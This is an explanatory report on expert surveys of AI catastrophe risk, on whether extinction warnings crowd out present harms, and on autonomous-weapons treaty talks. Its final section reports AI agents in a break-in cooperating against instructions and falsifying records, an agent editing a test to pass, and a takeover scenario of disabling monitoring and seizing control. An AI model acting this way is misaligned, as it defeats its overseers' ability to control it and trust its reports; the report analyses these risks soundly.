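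The 95% confidence interval for the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It reflects how much the raters' answers varied and does not measure whether specialists as a group are good at predicting catastrophes, which they may well not be. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Some of the experts had nominated themselves for the study, and all rated risks in their own fields, which they may take more seriously than outsiders would.

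The order of the risks could be more reliable than the percentages if experts exaggerated every risk by about the same amount. But the top few are too close together to rank with any confidence. Dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks all had an average severity score of 3.49 out of 5.

The study suggests that these experts did not think the worst dangers all lie in the distant future. They gave familiar problems such as inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, slightly higher than the 9% they gave misalignment.

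### What AI researchers say worries them most

The 3% comes from a University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

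The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 topics, assigning some answers to two or three of them. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come from how people use it.

The 3.4% excludes some closely related worries, such as alignment and control, which accounted for a further 4% of answers. This is part of why Karanam writes, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story". Karanam did most of the sorting and acknowledges that it required subjective judgment. Adding the answers about advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) brings the total to 12% at most, since one answer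 can count under more than one topic. Almost nine in ten researchers therefore had some other main worry.

It is harder to say how many of them feared a catastrophe, because the topics mostly describe the cause of a harm rather than its size. A researcher who worried that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic would probably count under malicious use, and so would one who worried about fake invoices. Karanam found that few respondents described a specific misuse. The survey is good evidence that rogue AI was not the first risk most researchers thought of in 2024, but weak evidence about how many expected AI to contribute to some large disaster.

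About half the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Tech Brew (2025) points out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If those models have persuaded more researchers that AGI is coming, the share worried about existential risk may have risen too.

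### Older estimates of the chance of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

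AI Impacts randomly assigned the other respondents similar questions, such as one that asked only about the next hundred years, to check whether the wording mattered. The medians were all 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for a probability at all. They argue that this treats the researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

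AI Impacts agrees that the answers are not reliable forecasts, but defends collecting them. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI took extinction seriously, which the survey showed was false. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they write it down. These are reasonable grounds for asking the question, but they do not justify treating the 5% as a measured risk.

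In the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, whose results came out in 2023, specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Saeri and colleagues cite the specialists' estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. The superforecasters' estimate was well below 1%. The two groups were still far apart after weeks of argument, which suggests that missing information was not the only reason they disagreed.

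### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | What people answered | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | Chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | Five years | 21% on average |
| UCL survey (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that worries them most | None given | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 2023 survey (AI Impacts) | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given in the main version | Median of 5% |
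| Forecasting tournament | Chance of extinction from AI | This century | About 3% among specialists |

The UCL percentage is a share of people, while the other three are probabilities. One researcher could easily give all four teams an answer close to the published result. Suppose she believes the following:

- AI-generated misinformation is almost certain to go on doing harm.
- There is a 20% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause a catastrophe on the Delphi scale by 2030, most likely through financial losses.
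- There is a 5% chance that AI ever causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, including a 3% chance of extinction this century.

Suppose one researcher takes part in all four studies. She tells the UCL team that misinformation worries her most, because she sees it every day. She answers 20% to the Delphi team, 5% to AI Impacts and 3% to the tournament. These answers don't contradict one another. If 100 researchers all held her views, the UCL team would report that 0% of them named existential risk, while AI Impacts would report a median of 5%.

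A survey respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about a harm she can see, or one that her own work could reduce. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 400 million, so extinction should worry her most if worry ought to track expected deaths, but respondents were not asked to make that calculation.

Much of the gap between the Delphi study's 21% and the tournament's 3% probably comes from their thresholds, because a $100 billion loss is far more likely than human extinction. The Delphi figure covers five years and the tournament's covers the rest of the century, so the time spans alone would make the tournament's figure larger. Spread evenly over that period, 3% is about 0.2% for every five years, roughly a hundredth of the Delphi figure. The tournament also asked about lesser catastrophes, but set the threshold at 800 million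 deaths, and its estimates for AI by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Experts' answers also depend on whether they choose from a list. When the UCL team gave researchers a list of possible negative effects, cybercrime was among the three they selected most often. In the open answers, only 1.2% mentioned security and 0.9% fraud, although some of those who wrote about malicious use probably had crime in mind. A list reminds people of dangers they take seriously but would not have thought of first, and the Delphi experts worked from one throughout.

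### Who took part

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the group agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The 78% therefore does not measure how large the experts thought the danger was.

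Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, and that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field thinks this lack of knowledge affects how people judge the risk, but being worried could also lead people to read about safety. Field recruited most of the sample from authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, too few to say much about safety researchers in general.

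About 10% of the 1,090 people Field invited replied. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15%. The UCL team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses it analysed came from about 4% of those invited. The Delphi team could calculate a rate for only some of its invitations, and 20% of the experts in that group completed the survey.

A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were twice as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, the true share of such researchers would be about 1.7% instead of 3.4%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 6.6%. Existential risk would be a minority worry either way, so the low response rate is not a good reason to dismiss that finding.

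The probability surveys are more exposed to this problem, because people alarmed about extinction may be keen to say so. AI Impacts tried to limit it by paying participants and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Its best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%, so it is hard to attribute the result to a few committed activists. But many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question before.

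Before a public event on existential risk from AI, a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey of researchers. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average, and their median was ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to people having chosen to attend. The question was also worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

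### Newer surveys

All of these studies took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the extinction warnings of September 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its methods page lists the results as "coming soon".

More recent evidence comes from people in other professions or addresses other questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) draws on a survey of people who work in national security. Mariami Tkeshelashvili explains in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most of them expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and that a "sizable minority" feared AI would escape human control. The respondents may know more than AI researchers about how governments would respond to such a system, but less about how likely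 anyone is to build one.

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold this policy preference because they fear extinction, job losses or something else.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI company employees, warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The letter shows that the concern extends well beyond a few people who have resigned, but it doesn't show what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many saw it and chose not to sign.

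The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has a panel of experts that it questions repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that framing effects, in which small changes of wording alter the answers, make it risky to compare one survey with another. Asking the same people the same questions avoids much of this problem. A rise in the panel's estimates after an event such as the July break-in would be better evidence that experts have changed their minds than a higher figure from a new group of volunteers.

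## Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Surveys show that an expert can fear both extinction and everyday fraud. Critics of the 2023 letters suspected that, in society as a whole, warnings about extinction leave less attention for harms that AI is already causing. Experiments on the public have found little sign of this, but the critics were mainly worried about governments, companies and funders, for which there is less evidence.

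### The argument and its missing premise

In its simplest form, the distraction hypothesis is an argument in three steps:

1. Attention is scarce.
2. Extinction warnings take a large share of the attention that AI receives.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they should.

Extinction warnings crowd out present harms only if the attention they draw would otherwise have gone to those harms. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month on the dangers of AI, eight about present harms and two about extinction. After a dramatic warning, it runs six about extinction. If the editors keep the total at ten, stories about present harms drop from eight to four. If they cut four sports stories instead, the newspaper still runs eight stories about present harms, but their share of the AI coverage falls from 80% to 57%. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the warning distracted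 from present harms. The warning might even bring them more attention by making readers curious about AI in general.

Critics usually have a more specific mechanism in mind, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from a 2023 editorial in Nature, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and remarks by Timnit Gebru and others. In this reconstruction, talk of extinction has four effects, and anything with those effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. Swoboda and colleagues then looked for evidence of each effect.

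| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives were already powerful, and in industries such as tobacco they played risks down |
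| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and when Google's image generator produced inaccurate and biased pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline for more testing |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

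The first two replies are the strongest because they offer a plausible cause other than extinction talk. The third depends on a few incidents. Google had to respond to a public embarrassment, so its response is weak evidence of what companies emphasise when they can choose the subject. Settling that question would require counting the topics in a large sample of company statements and meetings with officials.

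Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction risk, so a team with one budget has to choose. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and that is a reason to check their examples but not to assume they are wrong.

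### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, and nobody could take part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

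Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with the opening text of its article. One group read only about existential threats, another about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would not differ between groups.

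Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third.

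The table shows the difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. The two researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would normally pass the 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers also calculated adjusted P values, which correct for this. An adjusted P below 0.05 is conventionally taken as a real effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
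|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
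| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. They also rated immediate harms as more likely, and about equal in impact.

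The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment, which just misses the threshold after adjustment. As the distraction hypothesis predicts, people still thought immediate harms would happen but considered them less important. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop. The two results are further apart than chance alone would usually produce, so something else may explain the gap, such as the British participants or the rating method. Each person rated one statement of each type in the second experiment and all of the statements in the third.

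A study can also find "no significant effect" because it was too small to detect a real one. A rough calculation from the P values suggests that the third experiment could rule out, at the usual 95% level, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales for immediate harm. Any distraction among those participants was therefore small.

When Hoes announced the paper, she called the extinction warnings "sci-fi doom". The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes her result and criticizes the phrase, but points out that any bias on her part would have run against her finding.

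### What ratings leave out

The main weakness of the experiments is that participants could rate both biased algorithms and human extinction nine out of ten, whereas a journalist with limited space or a minister with limited time has to prioritize. The hypothesis assumes that attention is limited, so the best test would make people choose between risks. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports effects only for the ratings.

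The participants also read five headlines only once before answering. Critics worry about years of coverage, which could have a different effect because repetition might make a subject more prominent or people might tire of it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes puts the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

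### A test that forced people to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI to learn which would lead Americans to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people, using 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

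Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth of the six.

Each theme had only three messages, so one poorly worded message could make a big difference. In mental health, a single line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the theme's average. The existential messages might also have done better with different wording. The method only compares messages with each other, so coming last does not mean that people were indifferent. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

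The test did not compare people who had heard extinction warnings with people who had not, so it does not measure crowding out. But it does bear on the second step of the argument. If extinction is the theme least likely to get people to sign a petition, it is probably not taking many signatures away from campaigns about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low since 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" picked up in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. These findings all predate Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026.

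Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to deal with catastrophic risk, and they conclude that campaigners should pursue this by talking about jobs and children. They argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against larger dangers. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, since attention to present harms would help bring about protection against future ones. They admit that the strategy might not work, because legislators could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a misaligned agent.

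### Budgets, careers and legislators' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but does not settle whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms. Members of the public who worry equally about both dangers do not decide how a foundation spends its money. The review also cites the opposing view of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

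The evidence on funding is limited to a few grants. Swoboda and colleagues mention that funders kept supporting organisations that work on AI ethics. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising its support from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

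These grants suggest that funding did not suddenly collapse. But ChatGPT made every kind of AI research more fashionable in the same months, so work on present harms might have received even more money without the extinction warnings. Foundations also decide slowly, so they may have chosen some of the grants before the warnings. On the other hand, donors who fund extinction research out of concern for future generations might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, in which case their giving took no money from work on biased algorithms.

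Legislators' time is easier to observe because there is a public record. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. The California bills of 2024 also suggest that present harms were not crowded out. The best counterexample is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk were about dangers connected with catastrophe, and the fourth was about democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. That explains the agenda, but a minister who attended still spent most of those sessions on catastrophic risk.

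None of these studies followed research careers, where crowding out may be most likely. A doctoral student usually has one topic. If better-paid jobs in AI safety draw in students who would have studied discrimination, research on discrimination loses them even if public concern about it never changes. Researchers could check for this by tracking dissertation topics and job advertisements, starting before 2023. They could also track parliamentary hearings, comparing countries where the extinction warnings got a lot of coverage with countries where they got little. ChatGPT arrived everywhere at about the same time, so this comparison would help separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of its release.

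### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a useful test of how governments behave. AI-guided drones are already widely used, and it is a small technical step from these to weapons that choose their own targets. By November 2026, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing rules on autonomous weapons for about 13 years.

They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed properly. Each of its protocols is a separate agreement covering one type of weapon. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can veto a proposal, and they last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

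In September 2026 the member states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The day before, Le Poidevin had reported for Reuters that diplomats were doubtful because of American and Russian opposition. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

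The resolution asked only for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be binding or not, though people sometimes describe its 163 votes as votes for binding rules. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that some 100 states support legally binding rules. That is still most of the CCW's members.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, offered a slower version with 30 days over two years. The conference that had to decide opened on 16 November, and Russia delayed it on the first day by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the key sentence changed over the week.

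| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
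| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final version gives states two more years to write a document but leaves open whether it will be binding or prohibit anything. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons existing law forbids and which it only limits (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would see the glass as half empty.

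Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account of the closed meetings are second-hand. But Thöni confirmed that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the news agencies describe the outcome similarly. The agreement keeps a binding protocol possible, but any state that opposes one can block it again in 2028, so opponents lose very little from the delay.

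Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW. Other states did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons would lack some of the countries most likely to build such weapons.

### Who resisted, and why

The United States and Russia did most to weaken the text. Both wanted fewer limits on developing the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Israel also opposes binding rules. China's position is less clear. In 2025 Amnesty International counted it among the countries that preferred national guidelines or existing law, but it was not one of the five countries that voted against the October resolution.

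Cyprus Mail's *nations meet at un for killer robot talks as regulation lags* (2025) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2025 that the US government was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones. More accurate weapons can mean fewer stray explosions, but this is a reason to permit accurate weapons, and a treaty could do that while banning weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

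The United States also objects to international rules as such. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two votes. The new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, described his approach as "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

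Russia has explained its position less. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept negotiations of any kind. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in the war Russia is fighting, so it has an obvious reason not to limit their use.

Rivalry makes countries more reluctant to limit military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on the responsible use of military AI signed its declaration. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* describes a fear of falling behind rivals and quotes one participant as saying that Russia and China were "moving very fast". A government may refuse to be the first to give up autonomous weapons even if it would prefer that nobody had them.

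None of these reasons involves extinction. The timing doesn't fit the distraction hypothesis either, because the CCW had already gone 20 years without a new protocol before the extinction warnings of 2023. Since then, governments have given more attention to military AI in general, according to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of this increase, but crowding out would have reduced that attention.

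The Future of Life Institute, which is among the most vocal in warning about extinction, also sent its head of military AI governance to Geneva to argue for a treaty. It helped produce a poll in which 94% of British respondents supported one. A campaigning organisation's poll needs some caution, since the wording of the question can raise the level of support. But the institute's work shows that one organisation can work on both extinction risk and military AI.

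### The American measures of June 2026

The American government acted much faster on the most advanced AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

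Officials have given the public little information about the dangers they had in mind. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, chiefly by keeping sensitive technology away from adversaries. Their use suggests that officials were more concerned about misuse by hostile states or criminals than about an AI system escaping human control, but it does not prove that they had only one of these in mind. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot check which risks the tests cover. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and may have had more than one motive for its treatment of the company.

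The government moved within weeks on models that might become dangerous, but spent the autumn weakening rules on weapons that armies are close to using. This contrast supports the distraction hypothesis only if officials took extinction warnings seriously, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed Coxon's warning that September.

### Fears or interests

State interest explains the two US decisions better than extinction warnings do. In June the government gained early access to a powerful technology and some say over who else could have it. In Geneva, a treaty would have limited what its forces could do with that technology. A government that wanted to keep as much control as possible would have made both decisions even if no one had ever warned about extinction.

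Fear of losing to Russia or China, rather than fear of extinction, worked against rules on weapons. The same fear can hold back rules meant to prevent extinction, since a country may worry that if it slows its own AI development, a rival will not.

Evidence of commercial influence is weaker in Geneva than in domestic politics. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute accused the states that blocked progress of serving "tech bosses and arms profiteers", but she offered no evidence in her statement that companies had shaped their positions, and the military motive is enough to explain them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk partly because, he said, it might burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also argued that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous.

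That veto counts against the claim that extinction talk serves the industry by keeping regulators busy with the distant future. The bill would have regulated the largest companies to reduce catastrophic risk, and concern for those companies helped defeat it. Supporters of rules on present harms and supporters of rules on extinction risk may therefore lose more often to shared opponents than to each other. The British summit's agenda and doctoral students' choices of subject remain plausible cases of crowding out, because both involve dividing a fixed amount of time between subjects.

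## What the cases share and how effort should be divided

A minister or a student with limited time still has to choose which dangers to work on. That choice depends partly on what the four recent cases have in common and whether we can learn anything from them about the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger warned about.

| | Espionage with Claude | Hugging Face break-in | Drones in Ukraine | Minab strike | Extinction by misaligned AI |
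|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended the harm | Hackers, probably working for a state | No person | Soldiers and their commanders | No evidence that anyone meant to hit a school | No person |
| AI's causal share | 80–90% of the hands-on work; share of the damage unknown | Agents carried out the attack; human mistakes let them | Large against jammed targets, smaller against unprotected ones | Unknown | Almost total, by assumption |
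| Quality of evidence | One company's records, no named victims | Reports from the developer, the victim and outside investigators | Good for wide use, weaker for hit rates | Strong for the deaths, weak for AI's part | Arguments, laboratory tests and forecasts |
| Size | A handful of break-ins | 41 servers and five customer datasets | At least 111 civilians killed by short-range drones in July 2026, with or without AI | 157 to 168 deaths | About 8 billion deaths |
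| Was recovery possible? | Mostly, though stolen secrets stay stolen | Yes | Not for the dead | Not for the dead | No |
| Remedies | Monitoring of AI accounts, stronger networks | Isolation, faster response to alerts, changes in training | Rules on targets and approval, prosecution of attacks on civilians | Current target data, compulsory rechecks, a published investigation | Alignment research and limits on development, none of them proven |

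In these cases, greater harm does not mean that AI played a larger part. AI agents did nearly all the work at Hugging Face and caused little lasting damage, while AI's contribution is least clear at Minab, where more than 150 people died in one morning. Deaths in these cases are therefore a poor measure of AI's danger, because they mostly reflect the scale of the wars.

In all four recent cases, the organisation that knows most about what the AI did also has a stake in what others conclude. For example, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", a claim that outsiders can't check. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because the victim kept its own logs and OpenAI let outsiders read transcripts.

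Human checks were also weak in each case. The hackers approved break-ins after reading for a few minutes, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run continue, and American commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data. A drone operator approves the target but may be unable to call off the strike once jamming cuts the link. Requiring human oversight achieves little if the person responsible lacks the time or information to object.

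Unlike the other four, extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. The deaths at Minab cannot be undone either, but survivors can investigate them and change the procedures.

### Whether documented harms are evidence about catastrophe

An event is evidence of a coming catastrophe if it was more likely in a world heading for one than in a world that is not. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance starts with odds of 5 to 95. If they think the Hugging Face break-in was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction, the odds become 10 to 95 and the chance rises to about 9.5%. If they think it was equally likely in both worlds, the chance stays at 5%.

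The right division of effort depends on how current harms are connected to a possible catastrophe. The catastrophe might come from the same mechanism operating at a larger scale, or from many smaller harms that wear down institutions until they fail. The two might also be unrelated.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the break-in, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the same mechanism could operate at a larger scale. Six months before the July attack, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, she writes, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then disable the monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company as it handed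 over more of its work. By that time, governments and armies might depend on the same systems, which would let the agents seize power. She expects agents to be capable of setting up such an operation by about the end of February 2027.

The objection is that "50% of the way" has no unit, and later steps may be much harder than earlier ones. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would succeed about 3% of the time. At 80% each, it would succeed about 33% of the time. The break-in is good evidence about how the chain might start, because agents cooperated against their instructions and experimented with falsifying their records. It is much weaker evidence about how the chain might end, because no agent has kept control of a company that was trying to remove it. One reader of Cotra's post listed possible routes to a takeover, including a robot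 coup and the use of nuclear weapons, and thought most of them would be unavailable within six months.

The espionage campaign has a similar link to catastrophic misuse. Agents that can map a company's network can also map a power grid's, but causing lasting physical damage requires different knowledge than copying a database does.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, because each one is minor but together they can change the climate irreversibly.

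Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same blackout might have caused severe but temporary harm.

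One objection is that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to affect economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but the world recovered well enough to keep functioning, so it isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how the harms interact. Until someone does, the hypothesis is hard to test.

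The frauds, deepfakes and wrongful arrests in the incident databases fit this account better than the break-in at Hugging Face does, because they are numerous and can erode trust. To support the account, researchers would need to show that trust or the ability to govern is falling, that AI is a cause, and that recovery takes longer after each new shock, and they cannot infer any of these from a rising count of incidents.

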